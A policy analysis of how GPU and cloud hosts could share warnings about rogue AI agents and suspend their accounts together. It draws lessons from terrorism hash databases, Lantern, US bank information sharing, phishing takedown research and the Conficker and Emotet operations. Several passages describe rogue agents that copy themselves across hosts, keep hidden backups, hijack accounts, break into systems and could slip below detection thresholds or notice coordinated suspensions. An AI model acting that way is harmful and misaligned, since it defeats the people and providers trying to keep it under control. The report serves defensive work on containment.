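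The number of hashes per attack shows how hard it is to contain material once people have copied it. *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* (Kramer, 2022) reports that Twitch stopped the live stream of the 2022 Buffalo shooting within two minutes. The database now has 46,280 hashes labeled Buffalo. It has 90,772 for Christchurch and 119,764 for a killing in Udaipur, India, but only three for a shooting in Louisville that was also live-streamed. Even when the first company responds very quickly, other companies may be left with most of the work of containing the material.

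### How Lantern follows people between services

The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual exploitation, launched Lantern in 2023. It calls each shared clue a signal. A signal can be a web link, a hash, a keyword or information about an account. Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a case that began when Meta found a user in Brazil who appeared to have distributed abuse material. The signal then went through five stages:

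1. **Check.** Meta investigated and reported the case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States. Lantern requires a manual review before any upload.
2. **Upload.** Meta shared signals through ThreatExchange, the data-sharing system that hosts Lantern. Each signal needs at least one tag from an agreed list. One of them was a link to files on MEGA, a storage service.
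3. **Investigate.** MEGA reviewed the link manually and confirmed that it led to abuse material.
4. **Act.** MEGA disabled the link and closed four associated accounts.
5. **Report back.** MEGA found more related accounts and shared new signals about them through Lantern.

Brazilian police acted on Meta's report and rescued an infant.

In another case, the payments company Block used Meta's signals to find 18 Cash App accounts with suspected links to the sale or purchase of abuse material, and closed them all. The payments would have been hard to recognise without Meta's information, because a transfer between two people looks much the same whatever they are paying for.

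Meta also worked with MEGA during Lantern's pilot, and said then that MEGA's information had helped it remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts, which it reported to NCMEC. This is good evidence that information from a storage service can help a social network find such accounts, although Meta didn't say how many it would have found anyway.

By the end of 2025 Lantern had 31 companies, three of them financial institutions. Fifteen companies had shared signals during the year, up from eight in 2024. The signals were mostly about content:

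| Type of signal | Shared in 2025 | Share of total | Removed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web links | 574,702 | 58.4% | 18,243 |
| Hashes | 369,230 | 37.5% | 24,905 |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 32,729 | 3.3% | 609 |
| Account information | 6,941 | 0.7% | 453 |
| Total | 983,602 | 100% | 44,210 |

Companies reported that Lantern signals led them to act against 31,504 accounts in 2025 (31,485 in another passage of the same document), as well as 27,646 links and 17,778 pieces of content. The 2024 figure for accounts was about 100,000, according to the Tech Coalition, so it fell by more than two-thirds while the number of companies sharing signals nearly doubled.

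### What the figures leave out

The fall in accounts is hard to interpret. Companies shared less account information than the year before, which may explain part of it. But reporting outcomes is voluntary, and only 26 companies reported them, some of which were new to Lantern and still working out how to count them. The Tech Coalition therefore presents its figures as a minimum and warns that changes in reporting affect comparisons between years.

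It also describes the actions as new outcomes that Lantern made possible, because they exclude anything the company that uploaded the signal had already done. But the receiving company might have found the account without Lantern. In one case, signals from Meta led Roblox and Discord to new accounts but also matched some they had already removed. The Tech Coalition plans to count such matches, but that count won't show how many of the other accounts the companies would have found on their own a week later.

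The Tech Coalition also doesn't report how many signals pointed to innocent people, how many users appealed or how many got their accounts back. The count of 44,210 removed signals doesn't show how many were wrong, because companies also delete signals when their retention period ends. Anyone designing a scheme for compute providers would need these missing figures most, and could require members to report them from the start.

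GIFCT publishes even less about results. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against extremism, complained in *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* that GIFCT gave the number of hashes but not how much content companies had found or removed with them. GIFCT now gives much more detail about what the database contains, but the hash-sharing section of its 2025 report still has no total for matches or removals. Its members must publish their own transparency reports, which have to include removals in general but not how many began with a shared hash.

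### Objections from civil society

Secrecy makes the other problems harder to assess. Only GIFCT and participating members can open the hash database, so outside researchers can't check whether an entry belongs there. The companies have some reason to restrict access, since opening the database would help extremists test which copies get through. The Tech Coalition hired BSR, a consultancy, to assess Lantern's effects on human rights before its launch. As a compromise, BSR recommended an advisory board, checks on signal quality, and exploring outside audits and access for trusted researchers once Lantern was more established.

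The Tech Coalition says it used BSR's assessment to design Lantern's safeguards. It vets applicants, requires yearly training and reviews members' compliance. But its 2025 report gives no results from an outside audit of the signals, and BSR's original assessment came too early to measure how often companies made mistakes.

Critics also object to the definitions. GIFCT's *The Definitions and Legislation Project* acknowledges that there is no universally agreed definition of terrorism. At first, the database covered only groups on the UN's list for al-Qaida and ISIL. When BSR assessed GIFCT in 2021, many of the people it consulted thought this reflected a wider bias towards Islamist extremism and away from white supremacism. In reply, GIFCT (2021) published proposals for broadening the criteria.

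GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) then made material from unlisted groups eligible for the database if it met four tests. The material's producer must not be a government body, the material must show a recognisable sign of a violent extremist movement, that movement must be based on hatred of a protected group, and the material must call for violence. These tests can cover white supremacist groups that the UN list misses, but applying them requires more judgement. Platforms also can't tell from a hash whether a copy of a video is propaganda or belongs to a journalist or human rights archive.

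Digital-rights groups have warned that sharing can spread one company's mistake to all the others. GIFCT and the Tech Coalition reply that each company makes its own decision. This is a safeguard if reviewers examine each match afresh, but a busy reviewer may simply trust the label. Because 98% of GIFCT's hashes have no feedback, there is little public evidence about which happens. Mistakes can also do more harm when different kinds of company take part. BSR reviewed Lantern's expansion into finance separately because losing access to financial services can affect a person's other rights.

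Another worry is that governments could use shared databases to get content or accounts removed without a court order. According to GIFCT's *Governance*, governments have places on its advisory committee, but companies hold all the seats on its board. GIFCT also worked with the UK Home Office on a study of file-sharing services, which only members can read in full (Mellea and G., 2026, *GIFCT Partners with UK Home Office on File Sharing Report*). None of this is evidence that a government has forced anyone to add an entry to the database.

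Lantern's Cash App case shows how a government request to one company could affect accounts at another. It began with a police request to Meta and ended with Block closing accounts. The outcome seems good, since it contributed to several arrests, but a weaker or politically motivated request could have the same effect. Lantern's main protection against this is that members must assess government requests carefully and investigate signals themselves.

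### Would this work for agents?

Child abuse images suit hash sharing unusually well. The law defines most of them clearly, a hash stays useful for years, and a trained person can confirm what an image shows by looking at it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity, reports in *All-time hash data* that its staff assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025, grading each by eye and with further quality checks. Terrorist material is harder to judge because its meaning depends more on context, but a reviewer can still check a video by watching it.

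A host that receives a suspected agent's payment token has much less to examine, because the account may look like any other AI customer's. It may contain nothing illegal, and no law defines a rogue agent. The provider that reported the agent would therefore also have to share some of its evidence, such as what the agent attacked and when. Otherwise the other hosts couldn't investigate independently, and their decisions would all rest on one company's judgement.

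Providers could reduce the problem of defining rogue behaviour by starting with specific incidents, as GIFCT does with its attack labels. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face could have opened an incident and shared the hostname and storage account from its investigation under a common label. Providers would not have needed to agree on a general definition, because a break-in had plainly happened.

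Some of Lantern's rules would also work for compute providers. The Tech Coalition encourages companies to send several signals about each suspect, which improves the chance that at least one matches. When the suspect is a child, it restricts the signals to the company directly involved. Compute providers could do the same for hijacked accounts, so that a victim's details don't go to every member. Several of the companies that would matter already have experience with such arrangements. Google, Microsoft and Discord use GIFCT's database and take part in Lantern, while Cloudflare has enrolled in Lantern but doesn't yet contribute regularly.

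To handle rogue AI agents, Lantern would mainly need to change how companies act on signals. In 2025, 22 of its members used a web interface and only five had connected their own software, and each company investigated at its own pace. That is tolerable for images, because deleting one copy of a file doesn't cause the other copies to move, but an agent that loses an account at one host can start moving its other accounts before their hosts suspend them.

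## How do banks share suspicions about customers, and would their rules suit compute providers?

Lantern's members share details of suspects under an agreement among themselves. US banks do so under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which protects them from liability for sharing if they follow certain steps. Congress passed the law after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to help banks find terrorist funds and money laundering (disguising where criminal money came from). A launderer may pass money through several banks, each of which sees only a transfer that looks ordinary on its own. Cloud hosts have much the same problem with an agent that keeps its model at one host and its backup at another.

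### Sharing under section 314(b)

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, runs the program. Suppose a bank suspects that a customer is laundering money through a second bank. The regulation, eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, sets out what the two must do:

1. **Eligibility.** Both must be financial institutions that the law requires to have an anti-money-laundering program. Casinos and brokers can qualify as well as banks. An association can join only if all its members qualify.
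2. **Registration.** Each bank notifies FinCEN that it intends to share information. The notice lasts for one year.
3. **Checking.** The first bank takes reasonable steps to confirm that the second has registered, by looking at FinCEN's list or asking the bank directly.
4. **Purpose.** The first bank can share information to identify or report activity that it suspects may involve money laundering or terrorism. The second can use it for the same purpose, to decide whether to open or keep an account or make a transaction, and to meet its other anti-money-laundering duties.
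5. **Confidentiality.** Both must keep the information secure. The procedures they already use for customers' private data are enough.
6. **Safe harbour.** The law then protects them from liability for sharing the information and for not telling the customer. A bank that ignores the rules on registration, checking, use or security loses that protection.

The second bank doesn't have to reply or close the account. But if the exchange gives either bank reason to suspect a crime of this kind, that bank must usually file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. The banks can discuss the customer freely but can't reveal that a report exists, unless they are preparing one together.

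FinCEN updated its guidance in June 2026, and it now covers much of what compute providers would want to exchange. According to Sidley's *Beyond AML*, banks can share IP addresses, device numbers and decisions to close accounts, even while the activity is still happening. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026) adds that they can share attempted transactions and warn banks where the suspect may not yet be a customer. FinCEN says sharing helps catch repeat offenders who move between institutions to avoid detection, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* notes, and compute providers could face the same problem with rogue AIs that hop between them.

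The guidance also says suspected fraud is enough to justify sharing. Banks could therefore probably already use section 314(b) to share information about a rogue agent that funded itself through fraud. If the agent moved stolen money from a bank to a cryptocurrency exchange, the bank and the exchange could compare the addresses and devices it used, provided both had registered. The compute provider renting it GPUs couldn't take part, because it isn't a financial institution.

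### When investigators send the names

Under Section 314(a), by contrast, an investigating agency gives FinCEN the names of suspects, and financial institutions must search their records for them. The agency must certify that it has credible evidence and, in a money-laundering case, that the matter is significant and ordinary methods of investigation have failed. Under the process described in FinCEN's *Requirement for Information Sharing Between Government Agencies and Financial Institutions*, FinCEN posts requests on a secure website every two weeks. Banks check accounts from the past 12 months and transactions from the past six, and have two weeks to report any matches. A match is only a lead, and the agency still needs a subpoena or other legal process to get documents.

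FinCEN sent 1,065 requests covering 6,883 suspects in fiscal year 2025 and received 64,259 positive responses, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is about nine positive responses per suspect. Use has grown quickly, since FinCEN sent only 9,091 requests in total from late 2002 to June 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026).

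Some responses identify the wrong person. When FinCEN asked for comments on the program in 2025, six of the eight organisations that commented on it wanted more identifying details in each request to reduce false matches. The time that searches take is also uncertain. FinCEN estimates about 44 hours a year for an average institution, but it bases this on only about 580 names, less than a tenth of the number in its own review for 2025.

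A similar system for compute would reach hosts that had never heard of each other, and each host would reveal only its matches. But if a request just missed one posting, getting all the answers could take nearly four weeks, which is far too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

Neither part of section 314 freezes money. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program is closer to a coordinated suspension, because FinCEN asks its counterparts in other countries to help stop stolen funds. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN received reports of $362.6 million in thefts. Its partners froze $182.2 million, about half, and victims got back $95.5 million of that. A central office with contacts abroad can evidently get accounts frozen, but the program handled only 392 referrals that year, and its process began after a victim had noticed the loss.

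### How much do banks share?

Banks were slow to join the voluntary program. By December 2012, ten years after it began, about 4,000 institutions had taken part, 18% of the number in the mandatory program. Bank regulators gave the Treasury's inspector general several reasons, reported in *FinCEN's 314 Information Sharing Programs Are Useful But Need FinCEN's Attention* (Treasury OIG, 2017). They said banks worried about meeting the exact terms of the safe harbour and about breaking privacy law. Some banks also feared that a competitor would use what it learned about a customer to make that customer a better offer. GPU hosts may well have the same fear, because they compete for a small number of very large customers.

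Participation has since improved. The latest figures are from before the June 2026 guidance:

| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions registered under 314(b) | over 6,100 | over 7,200 |
| Institutions that mentioned 314(b) in a suspicious activity report | 1,693 | over 1,690 |
| Reports that mentioned 314(b) | 48,223 | over 65,480 |
| All suspicious activity reports | 4.7 million | 4.8 million |

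The number of reports mentioning 314(b) rose by about 36%, but the number of institutions filing them hardly changed. Fewer than a quarter of registered institutions mentioned it in any report, and only 1.4% of all reports did. These figures may understate how much banks share, because an exchange that clears a customer leads to no report. They also don't show how many crimes the sharing helped to stop. At the time of Treasury OIG's audit, FinCEN asked investigators whether 314(a) was useful but didn't ask banks the same about 314(b).

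*Anti-Money Laundering*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, draws on seven group interviews with 46 people from banks and other financial companies. In three of the interviews, people said that replies to 314(b) requests sometimes came after the 30-day deadline for filing a suspicious activity report, or never came. In four, people suggested reforms such as a standard form, wider coverage of fraud and cybercrime, and compulsory participation. The sample is small, but one would expect slow replies when a program sets no deadline and lets banks ignore requests. A compute scheme that copied the program would probably have the same weakness.

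### Threat data and handling labels

Banks also exchange information through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a nonprofit that the industry set up in 1999. Its members are banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms, which pay a fee to join. They share malicious IP addresses, malware hashes, and reports of fake websites, software flaws and recent attacks. Some of this goes directly from one company's software to another's.

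Members label what they share to show how far a recipient can pass it on. The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams in many industries use. Its current version has five:

- **Red:** only the people who received it.
- **Amber+Strict:** only the recipient's own organisation.
- **Amber:** the recipient's organisation and those of its clients who need to know.
- **Green:** the wider community, but not the public.
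- **Clear:** anyone.

Compute providers could adopt these labels immediately, but they would need to be careful with plain Amber, because a host might use it to warn its clients about an attack, and the rogue agent could be one of those clients. Amber+Strict would be safer for any information that could reveal to an agent that hosts had found it.

FS-ISAC mostly deals with attackers, while section 314(b) deals with customers. A bank can block a malicious address it gets from FS-ISAC without knowing who is behind it. To decide whether to keep an account, the bank needs information about the account holder, which is much more sensitive. A rogue agent that rents GPUs is both an attacker and a customer. The host that finds it could share its malware hashes as FS-ISAC members do, but sharing its name, payment token or sign-up details would need protections more like those of section 314(b).

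### Singapore's thresholds for sharing

Section 314(b) leaves each bank to judge whether it is suspicious enough to share. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, took a stricter approach with COSMIC, a platform it launched in April 2024 with six large banks. It covers three risks: the misuse of companies to hide illegal activity, the misuse of trade finance, and the funding of weapons programs in breach of sanctions. A bank can share a customer's information only if the customer shows enough of an agreed set of warning signs. The threshold rises with how widely the bank wants to share:

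- **Request:** a bank that sees some warning signs can ask another bank for information about the customer.
- **Provide:** if the signs are stronger, it can send information to another bank without waiting for a request.
- **Alert:** if it has reported the customer to the authorities and decided to end the relationship, it can put the customer on a watchlist for all the participating banks.

Sharing was voluntary when the platform opened, and the law protects banks that share with reasonable care and in good faith.

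Compute providers could use similar steps to limit false matches. One weak clue, such as a shared network address, might justify asking one other host about it. Two independent clues might justify sending the evidence to hosts the agent has probably used, and a confirmed break-in might justify alerting everyone. The providers would have to keep the exact thresholds secret, or an agent could stay just below them. They would also need a way to skip steps in an emergency, because an agent could move while a host was still collecting enough clues to send an alert.

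### Customers who lose accounts without knowing why

All these programs could lead banks to close an innocent person's account. Suppose one bank shares a mistaken suspicion and a second closes the customer's account. Under section 314(b), neither has to tell the customer about the exchange, and the second bank can't reveal any suspicious activity report it has filed. The regulation gives the customer no way to see the information, correct it or appeal. If a third bank hears the same suspicion, it may refuse to open an account for the customer.

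Nobody seems to have published figures on how often this happens. There is some evidence that customers can lose their accounts on suspicion alone, although it concerns reports to the government rather than sharing between banks. JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* suggests that customers may have lost access to banking over time because banks were expected to drop anyone they had reported many times.

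Defenders of secrecy reply that a warning would give a real launderer time to move the money. They can also argue that each bank makes its own decision, and that a second bank's records may clear a customer by explaining an odd transfer. These points are reasonable, but a bank has little reason to give a suspected customer the benefit of the doubt. It earns little from one ordinary account, while FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025. Singapore addresses this more directly, since banks there aren't supposed to drop a customer solely because of information from COSMIC, and should give the customer a chance to explain first.

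Compute providers can't safely ask a suspected rogue agent to explain itself before they act, but they don't need to keep their suspicions secret for long. A criminal investigation into a customer's money can last for years, whereas a provider mainly needs secrecy until it and the other providers have suspended the agent's accounts. It could then tell each customer what kind of clue had matched and which company to contact about a mistake. If the match was wrong, the provider could restore the account quickly.

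### Two GPU hosts under the same rules

Suppose a country has copied section 314(b) for compute, with a government office in place of FinCEN. Two GPU rental firms, Alder and Birch, have registered. On Tuesday morning, Alder's staff find that a rented machine is guessing passwords on a hospital's website. The same account is running a language model and sending backups to a private server elsewhere, so Alder suspects a rogue agent.

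Alder checks the office's list and sees that Birch has registered. It sends Birch the customer's public login key, a hash of the start-up script, the address of the backup server and some of its logs. Alder can share these even though it doesn't know whether the agent has an account at Birch.

Birch finds two matches. The first is an account that was opened on Sunday and has the same login key and script. Birch looks at what the account is doing, concludes that the agent controls it and suspends it. The second is the account of a small software company that owns the backup server. The company has been a customer for three years, and its account shows nothing unusual. The agent has probably broken into the server, so Birch leaves the account open. Birch reports both findings to the office, which might notice that a third host has reported the same key.

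So far the rules have worked well, but there are four problems:

- **Warning the victim.** Birch would like to tell the software company about its server. That isn't clearly one of the permitted uses, so the copied rules should add it.
- **Timing.** Birch could have waited a month to reply. Nothing required Alder to hold off its own suspension until Birch was ready, either.
- **Unregistered hosts.** If the agent also has an account at a third firm that hasn't registered, Alder can't warn that firm under the safe harbour.
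- **Wrong suspensions.** The safe harbour covers sharing the information and not telling the customer. If Birch had suspended the software company by mistake, the company could still have sued over the lost work.

The hosts could fix the timing problem by agreeing on a deadline for replies and a common time to suspend, but section 314(b) offers no model for either.

### What banks have that hosts lack

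Hosts could reproduce much of this by contract. A trade body could keep the register, and members could promise to keep shared information secure and use it only against rogue agents. Four things that support the banks' system would be harder to copy.

GAO's *USA Patriot Act* (2005) explains that section 326 of the Act required minimum standards for how banks verify customers' identities, so two banks can usually compare a verified name and date of birth. Two GPU hosts may have only an email address and a payment card to compare. Governments have so far mostly proposed identity rules for cloud hosts rather than enforced them, and such rules would do little about hijacked accounts.

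Supervisors also examine banks' anti-money-laundering programs and can punish failures, which puts some pressure on banks to share even where sharing is voluntary. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the main US bank regulators, sent banks a letter about section 314(b) in July 2026, and Sidley expects that examiners may now ask whether a bank's sharing procedures are too narrow or too slow. No comparable examiner checks whether a GPU host acts on warnings about rogue agents.

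The third difference is the safe harbour. A contract between hosts can stop them from suing each other, but it can't protect them from other people's claims as a statute can. Existing laws on sharing cybersecurity data might cover some of what hosts would exchange. FinCEN believes the banks' safe harbour covers fraud, but according to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, no court has decided whether it does, and a later administration could change the guidance.

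Finally, money laundering is a legally defined crime with a long list of underlying offences, so a bank knows roughly what to look for. Hosts have no legal definition of a rogue agent. Laws against breaking into computers would cover an attack like the one in July 2026, but not an agent that had escaped its developer, paid its bills with honest earnings and so far harmed nobody. Lawmakers would have to define what makes such an agent rogue before hosts could share customer data about it under rules like the banks'.

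## How fast would a joint suspension have to be, and could it happen all at once?

Hosts would have to outpace a rogue agent in two ways. Over hours and days, they would need to find and close its accounts faster than it opened new ones. When they acted together, they would need to disable every account before a surviving copy could restart the others, which might take a minute or two. The banks' rules set no deadline for either step, so the best evidence on timing comes from people who remove fake websites and fight malware.

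### How long takedowns take

Criminals who run phishing sites can lose one machine and carry on from another, much as an agent could. Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, tracked 1,695 ordinary phishing sites reported over eight weeks, checking each twice an hour. Within 24 hours of being reported, 57% were gone. The median site lasted about 20 hours, but the mean was 62 hours because a minority survived for weeks, one for more than 17. These figures leave out sites that had already disappeared by the first check, so they somewhat overstate how long a typical site lasted.

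Moore and Clayton think removal times vary so much because a removal depends on several separate conditions, such as somebody detecting the site and the hosting company being used to such requests. A joint suspension also requires every host to be ready. If five hosts each had an independent 57% chance of acting within a day, the chance of all five doing so would be about 6%.

One gang, known as rock-phish, accounted for about half of all reports. It spread its fake bank sites across a pool of domain names and hijacked machines, so if one machine went offline, visitors reached the same site through another. Its domains lasted 95 hours on average. On days when it lost many machines, it usually added many too (a correlation of 0.74), which suggests it had automated the replacements. The number of domains removed each day was almost unrelated to the number of machines removed (a correlation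 of 0.14), so the companies removing domains and those removing machines were probably not coordinating.

Once in the eight weeks, all the gang's sites went down at the same time because the servers that turned its domain names into addresses all failed. Defenders could similarly look for something that all of a rogue agent's copies need, such as one wallet or one model vendor.

### What silence and vague reports cost

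Banks hire specialist companies to get phishing sites removed. These companies said they needed only a few hours, yet the sites Moore and Clayton studied lasted for days. In a second study in 2008, the two researchers traced much of the difference to a lack of sharing, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*. Sites lasted about five days longer if the company with the contract never learned of them, and about two days longer if it learned of them later than someone else did. Using two companies' data and a rough model of losses, the researchers estimated that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk. Companies did not know about more than a third of the pages imitating banks that they were supposed to remove, according to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*.

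An executive at Cyveillance, a company that finds phishing sites, objected that forced sharing would make protection worse, because finding the sites is expensive and companies that had to give their findings to weaker competitors might stop investing in it. This objection seems weaker for GPU hosts, since they sell computing power and few customers choose a host for its skill at finding rogue agents. It would apply to a security company that sold that detection.

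Detailed reports get faster results. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) found that 32% of websites spreading malware were clean a day after a detailed notice, compared with 13% of sites with no notice from the researchers. After 16 days the figures were 62% and 45%. Reports with little detail worked about as well as no report, and a second notice from another source didn't help. A host that warns others about a rogue agent should therefore include its evidence in the first notice. But 38% of the sites reported in detail were still infected after 16 days, so notices alone are much too slow to contain an agent.

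These studies are old and measure removals that nobody tried to synchronise. Newer research hasn't settled the matter. Vasek, Weeden and Moore (2016) noted in *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers* that few people had measured the benefits of sharing abuse data. According to Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), earlier work on how long phishing sites last had not established what caused them to come down.

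### Stopping a model inside one company

A single company can act far more quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* announced a system that stops the output of any model in the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that a monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of a job that should stop. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The 35 seconds come from stored permissions that take time to expire, a delay OpenAI is trying to remove.

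Somebody still has to decide to stop the job. OpenAI's responders must pause suspicious activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), so an alert should lead to a stop within a little over half an hour. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders took about five and a half hours to begin halting the runs.

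Several hosts couldn't easily match this. OpenAI knows which jobs are its own, and it doesn't need to persuade a competitor that the evidence is good. It can also accept a drastic safeguard. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, every request for model output that depends on it is refused until the system is working again. That is sensible for research jobs, but a joint scheme would have to leave accounts running if the shared system broke down. Otherwise a single fault could cut off every member's customers.

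Control Room also stops only the model, and not any script that an agent has left on somebody else's machine.

### When accounts multiply faster than hosts close them

A simple model shows how fast hosts would need to be. Suppose that each working account opens *r* new accounts an hour. An account lasts *Tm* hours on average at a member of the scheme and *Tn* hours at a non-member, and a share *q* of new accounts is at non-members. Over its lifetime, the average account then opens *R* new ones, where

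*R* = *r*[(1 − *q*)*Tm* + *qTn*].

The agent's number of accounts grows if *R* is more than 1 and shrinks, eventually to zero, if *R* is less than 1.

Take an agent that opens one new account a day from each account it has, so that *r* is 1/24. Members suspend its accounts after 6 hours on average and non-members after 720 hours, or 30 days. If it uses only members, *R* is 6/24, or 0.25, and it soon dies out. Setting *R* equal to 1 gives the share of non-member accounts at which it can just keep going:

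*q* = (24 − 6) / (720 − 6) ≈ 2.5%.

If more than about one new account in 40 is at a non-member, the population grows. Other values give different thresholds:

| New accounts per account | Lifetime at members | Lifetime at non-members | Population grows if the non-member share exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a day | 6 hours | 30 days | 2.5% |
| 1 a day | Almost zero | 30 days | 3.3% |
| 1 a day | 6 hours | 3 days | 27% |
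| 1 a day | 24 hours | 30 days | 0% |
| 4 a day | 1 hour | 30 days | 0.7% |

Once members act within hours, making them faster achieves little. If they suspended every account almost as soon as it opened, the threshold would rise only from 2.5% to 3.3%. Getting the non-members to act within three days would raise it to 27%. Members would therefore gain much more from recruiting slow hosts than from acting faster themselves, although some hosts have reasons to stay out.

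The lifetimes in the model begin when the agent opens an account, so they include the time before anybody notices it. An undetected account at a member lasts as long as one at a non-member and does the same damage. Detection could easily matter more than membership. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring of its own models on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight all ten times. The attacks were designed for the test, and a cloud host would be looking for different behaviour. But if members missed even 5% of an agent's accounts, the population in the first row of the table would grow even without accounts at non-members.

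The averages must also be means rather than medians. At one new account a day, a phishing site with the median lifetime in 2007 would have produced 0.8 successors, which suggests a shrinking population. A site with the mean lifetime would have produced 2.6, so the population would have grown. A host that takes down most accounts quickly but misses a few for months can therefore have a short median takedown time while the number of accounts keeps growing.

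Now suppose the agent opens 10% of its new accounts at non-members. *R* is then about 3.2, and the number of accounts doubles every five or six days. Members close accounts so quickly that nearly four fifths of those running at any moment are at non-members. If every member suspended the agent's accounts at the same moment, the agent would lose only about a fifth of its accounts and would replace them within days.

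The model favors the agent by assuming that it can always pay for another account and pass the checks for opening one. The model also treats each discovery as separate, though finding one account may lead hosts to several others. But it keeps *q* fixed, and an agent that noticed how quickly members closed its accounts would open more of them elsewhere.

### Suspend at once, or wait?

A host that immediately suspends the first account it finds warns the agent, as in the earlier example of hosts A, B and C. Waiting until the other hosts are ready keeps the clues useful, but it also lets the agent keep working.

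The harm from waiting depends mostly on what the agent is doing. If ten accounts each open one more a day, there will be 12 or 13 after six hours. That increase matters little if the hosts use the time to find most of the agent's other accounts. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrative access in less than 13 hours, so hosts that waited overnight for a complete set of matches would have let the worst of the attack happen. It seems right to suspend accounts immediately if an agent is breaking into somebody's systems, and to wait a few hours if it is doing little besides paying its bills.

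A host could also limit the damage without revealing what it knew. It could tell the account that no more GPUs were available, which is common enough to be believable. It could also slow the account's outgoing traffic, so that copying the weights elsewhere would take longer. A capable agent might still become suspicious, especially if several hosts claimed to be out of GPUs at the same moment.

When the hosts act, the gap between the first suspension and the last should be shorter than the time the agent needs to notice and restart. The script at host B checked on the main copy every minute, and after a failed check it only had to start another machine and load the model. The self-copying agent that Air and colleagues tested took about 54 minutes per hop, but an agent with a backup in place wouldn't have to break into a machine or transfer its weights first. So hosts should probably aim to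 finish within about a minute.

Hosts can easily agree on a time to suspend the accounts, because computers routinely keep their clocks within a fraction of a second of one another. Suspending them all at once is harder, because hosts' systems take different amounts of time to carry out a command. Hosts could measure those delays in rehearsals and stagger their commands so that the suspensions take effect together.

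### Conficker and Emotet

The nearest thing to a large joint suspension by private companies was the fight against Conficker, a worm (self-spreading malware) that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of 250 domain names and checked them for new instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of the names to take control. Defenders could work out the same list in advance, so Microsoft, security companies, researchers and domain registry operators formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block the names first.

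The author responded with a new version, which reached nearly a million infected machines despite the blocking and generated 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April 2009. The group had less than three weeks to organise with more than 100 countries, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study based on interviews with 15 members. It blocked most of what it needed to, and nearly everyone interviewed thought it had kept the author from controlling the machines. But the new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines. *Conficker Summary and Review*, by ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, records that this network was still in place after May 2009.

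The Conficker Working Group considered its biggest failure to be that it never cleaned the infected machines. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders had taken over the domains, even though the attackers had abandoned Conficker. Those machines were fairly harmless because nobody was giving them orders. An agent running its own model needs no orders, so cutting its communications would achieve much less. An agent that depends on a vendor's model is more like Conficker, because its harness can survive a suspension but would have no model to direct it.

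Defenders against Conficker could also calculate where the infected machines would connect next. They would rarely have that advantage against an agent, because nobody can calculate where it will open its next account.

Emotet shows that a criminal network can recover from a well-timed takedown. It was a network of infected computers whose operators sold access to other criminals. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers in an operation coordinated by the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust. Infected machines then contacted servers under police control, and in April an update removed the malware from those machines. In November 2021, criminals rebuilt Emotet using TrickBot, a separate network of infected machines that the operation had not touched.

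The police had removed Emotet's servers and most of its infections, but some of the people and code behind it survived. A joint suspension of a rogue agent's accounts could fail in the same way if one backup survived on a machine that no host had matched to the agent. If that copy opened one account a day, and each new account did the same, the agent would have more than ten accounts again within four days. Emotet took ten months to return, which gave its potential victims useful time, but an automated agent might give hosts far less.

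### From a match to a hold

Hosts would need a procedure that they had agreed and practised before an incident. The times below are illustrative, for an agent that isn't causing serious harm yet:

1. **First hour.** The host that finds the agent sends the others its indicators, the evidence behind them and the name of whoever first observed each one. It marks whether the agent seems to have opened the account or hijacked it. Recipients confirm that they have the message and don't contact the customer.
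2. **Second and third hours.** Each host searches its accounts, and a member of staff checks the matches. The hosts copy billing records, login records and network logs, which they can do without touching the agent's machines.
3. **Fourth hour.** A coordinator sets a start time. Hosts that aren't ready don't delay the others beyond an agreed limit. If anyone sees the agent copying its weights, breaking into something or closing accounts, the coordinator brings the start forward.
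4. **Start time.** Every host places a temporary hold on its confirmed matches. It pauses the machines, cuts their network connections, disables login keys and stops the account from renting anything else. It deletes nothing.
5. **The next few hours.** Hosts save the contents of disks and memory, then search again for accounts that appeared just before or after the start. Staff review every hold.
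6. **Within a day.** Each hold ends automatically unless the host decides that the evidence justifies a longer suspension. Hosts send corrections to everyone who received the original indicators.

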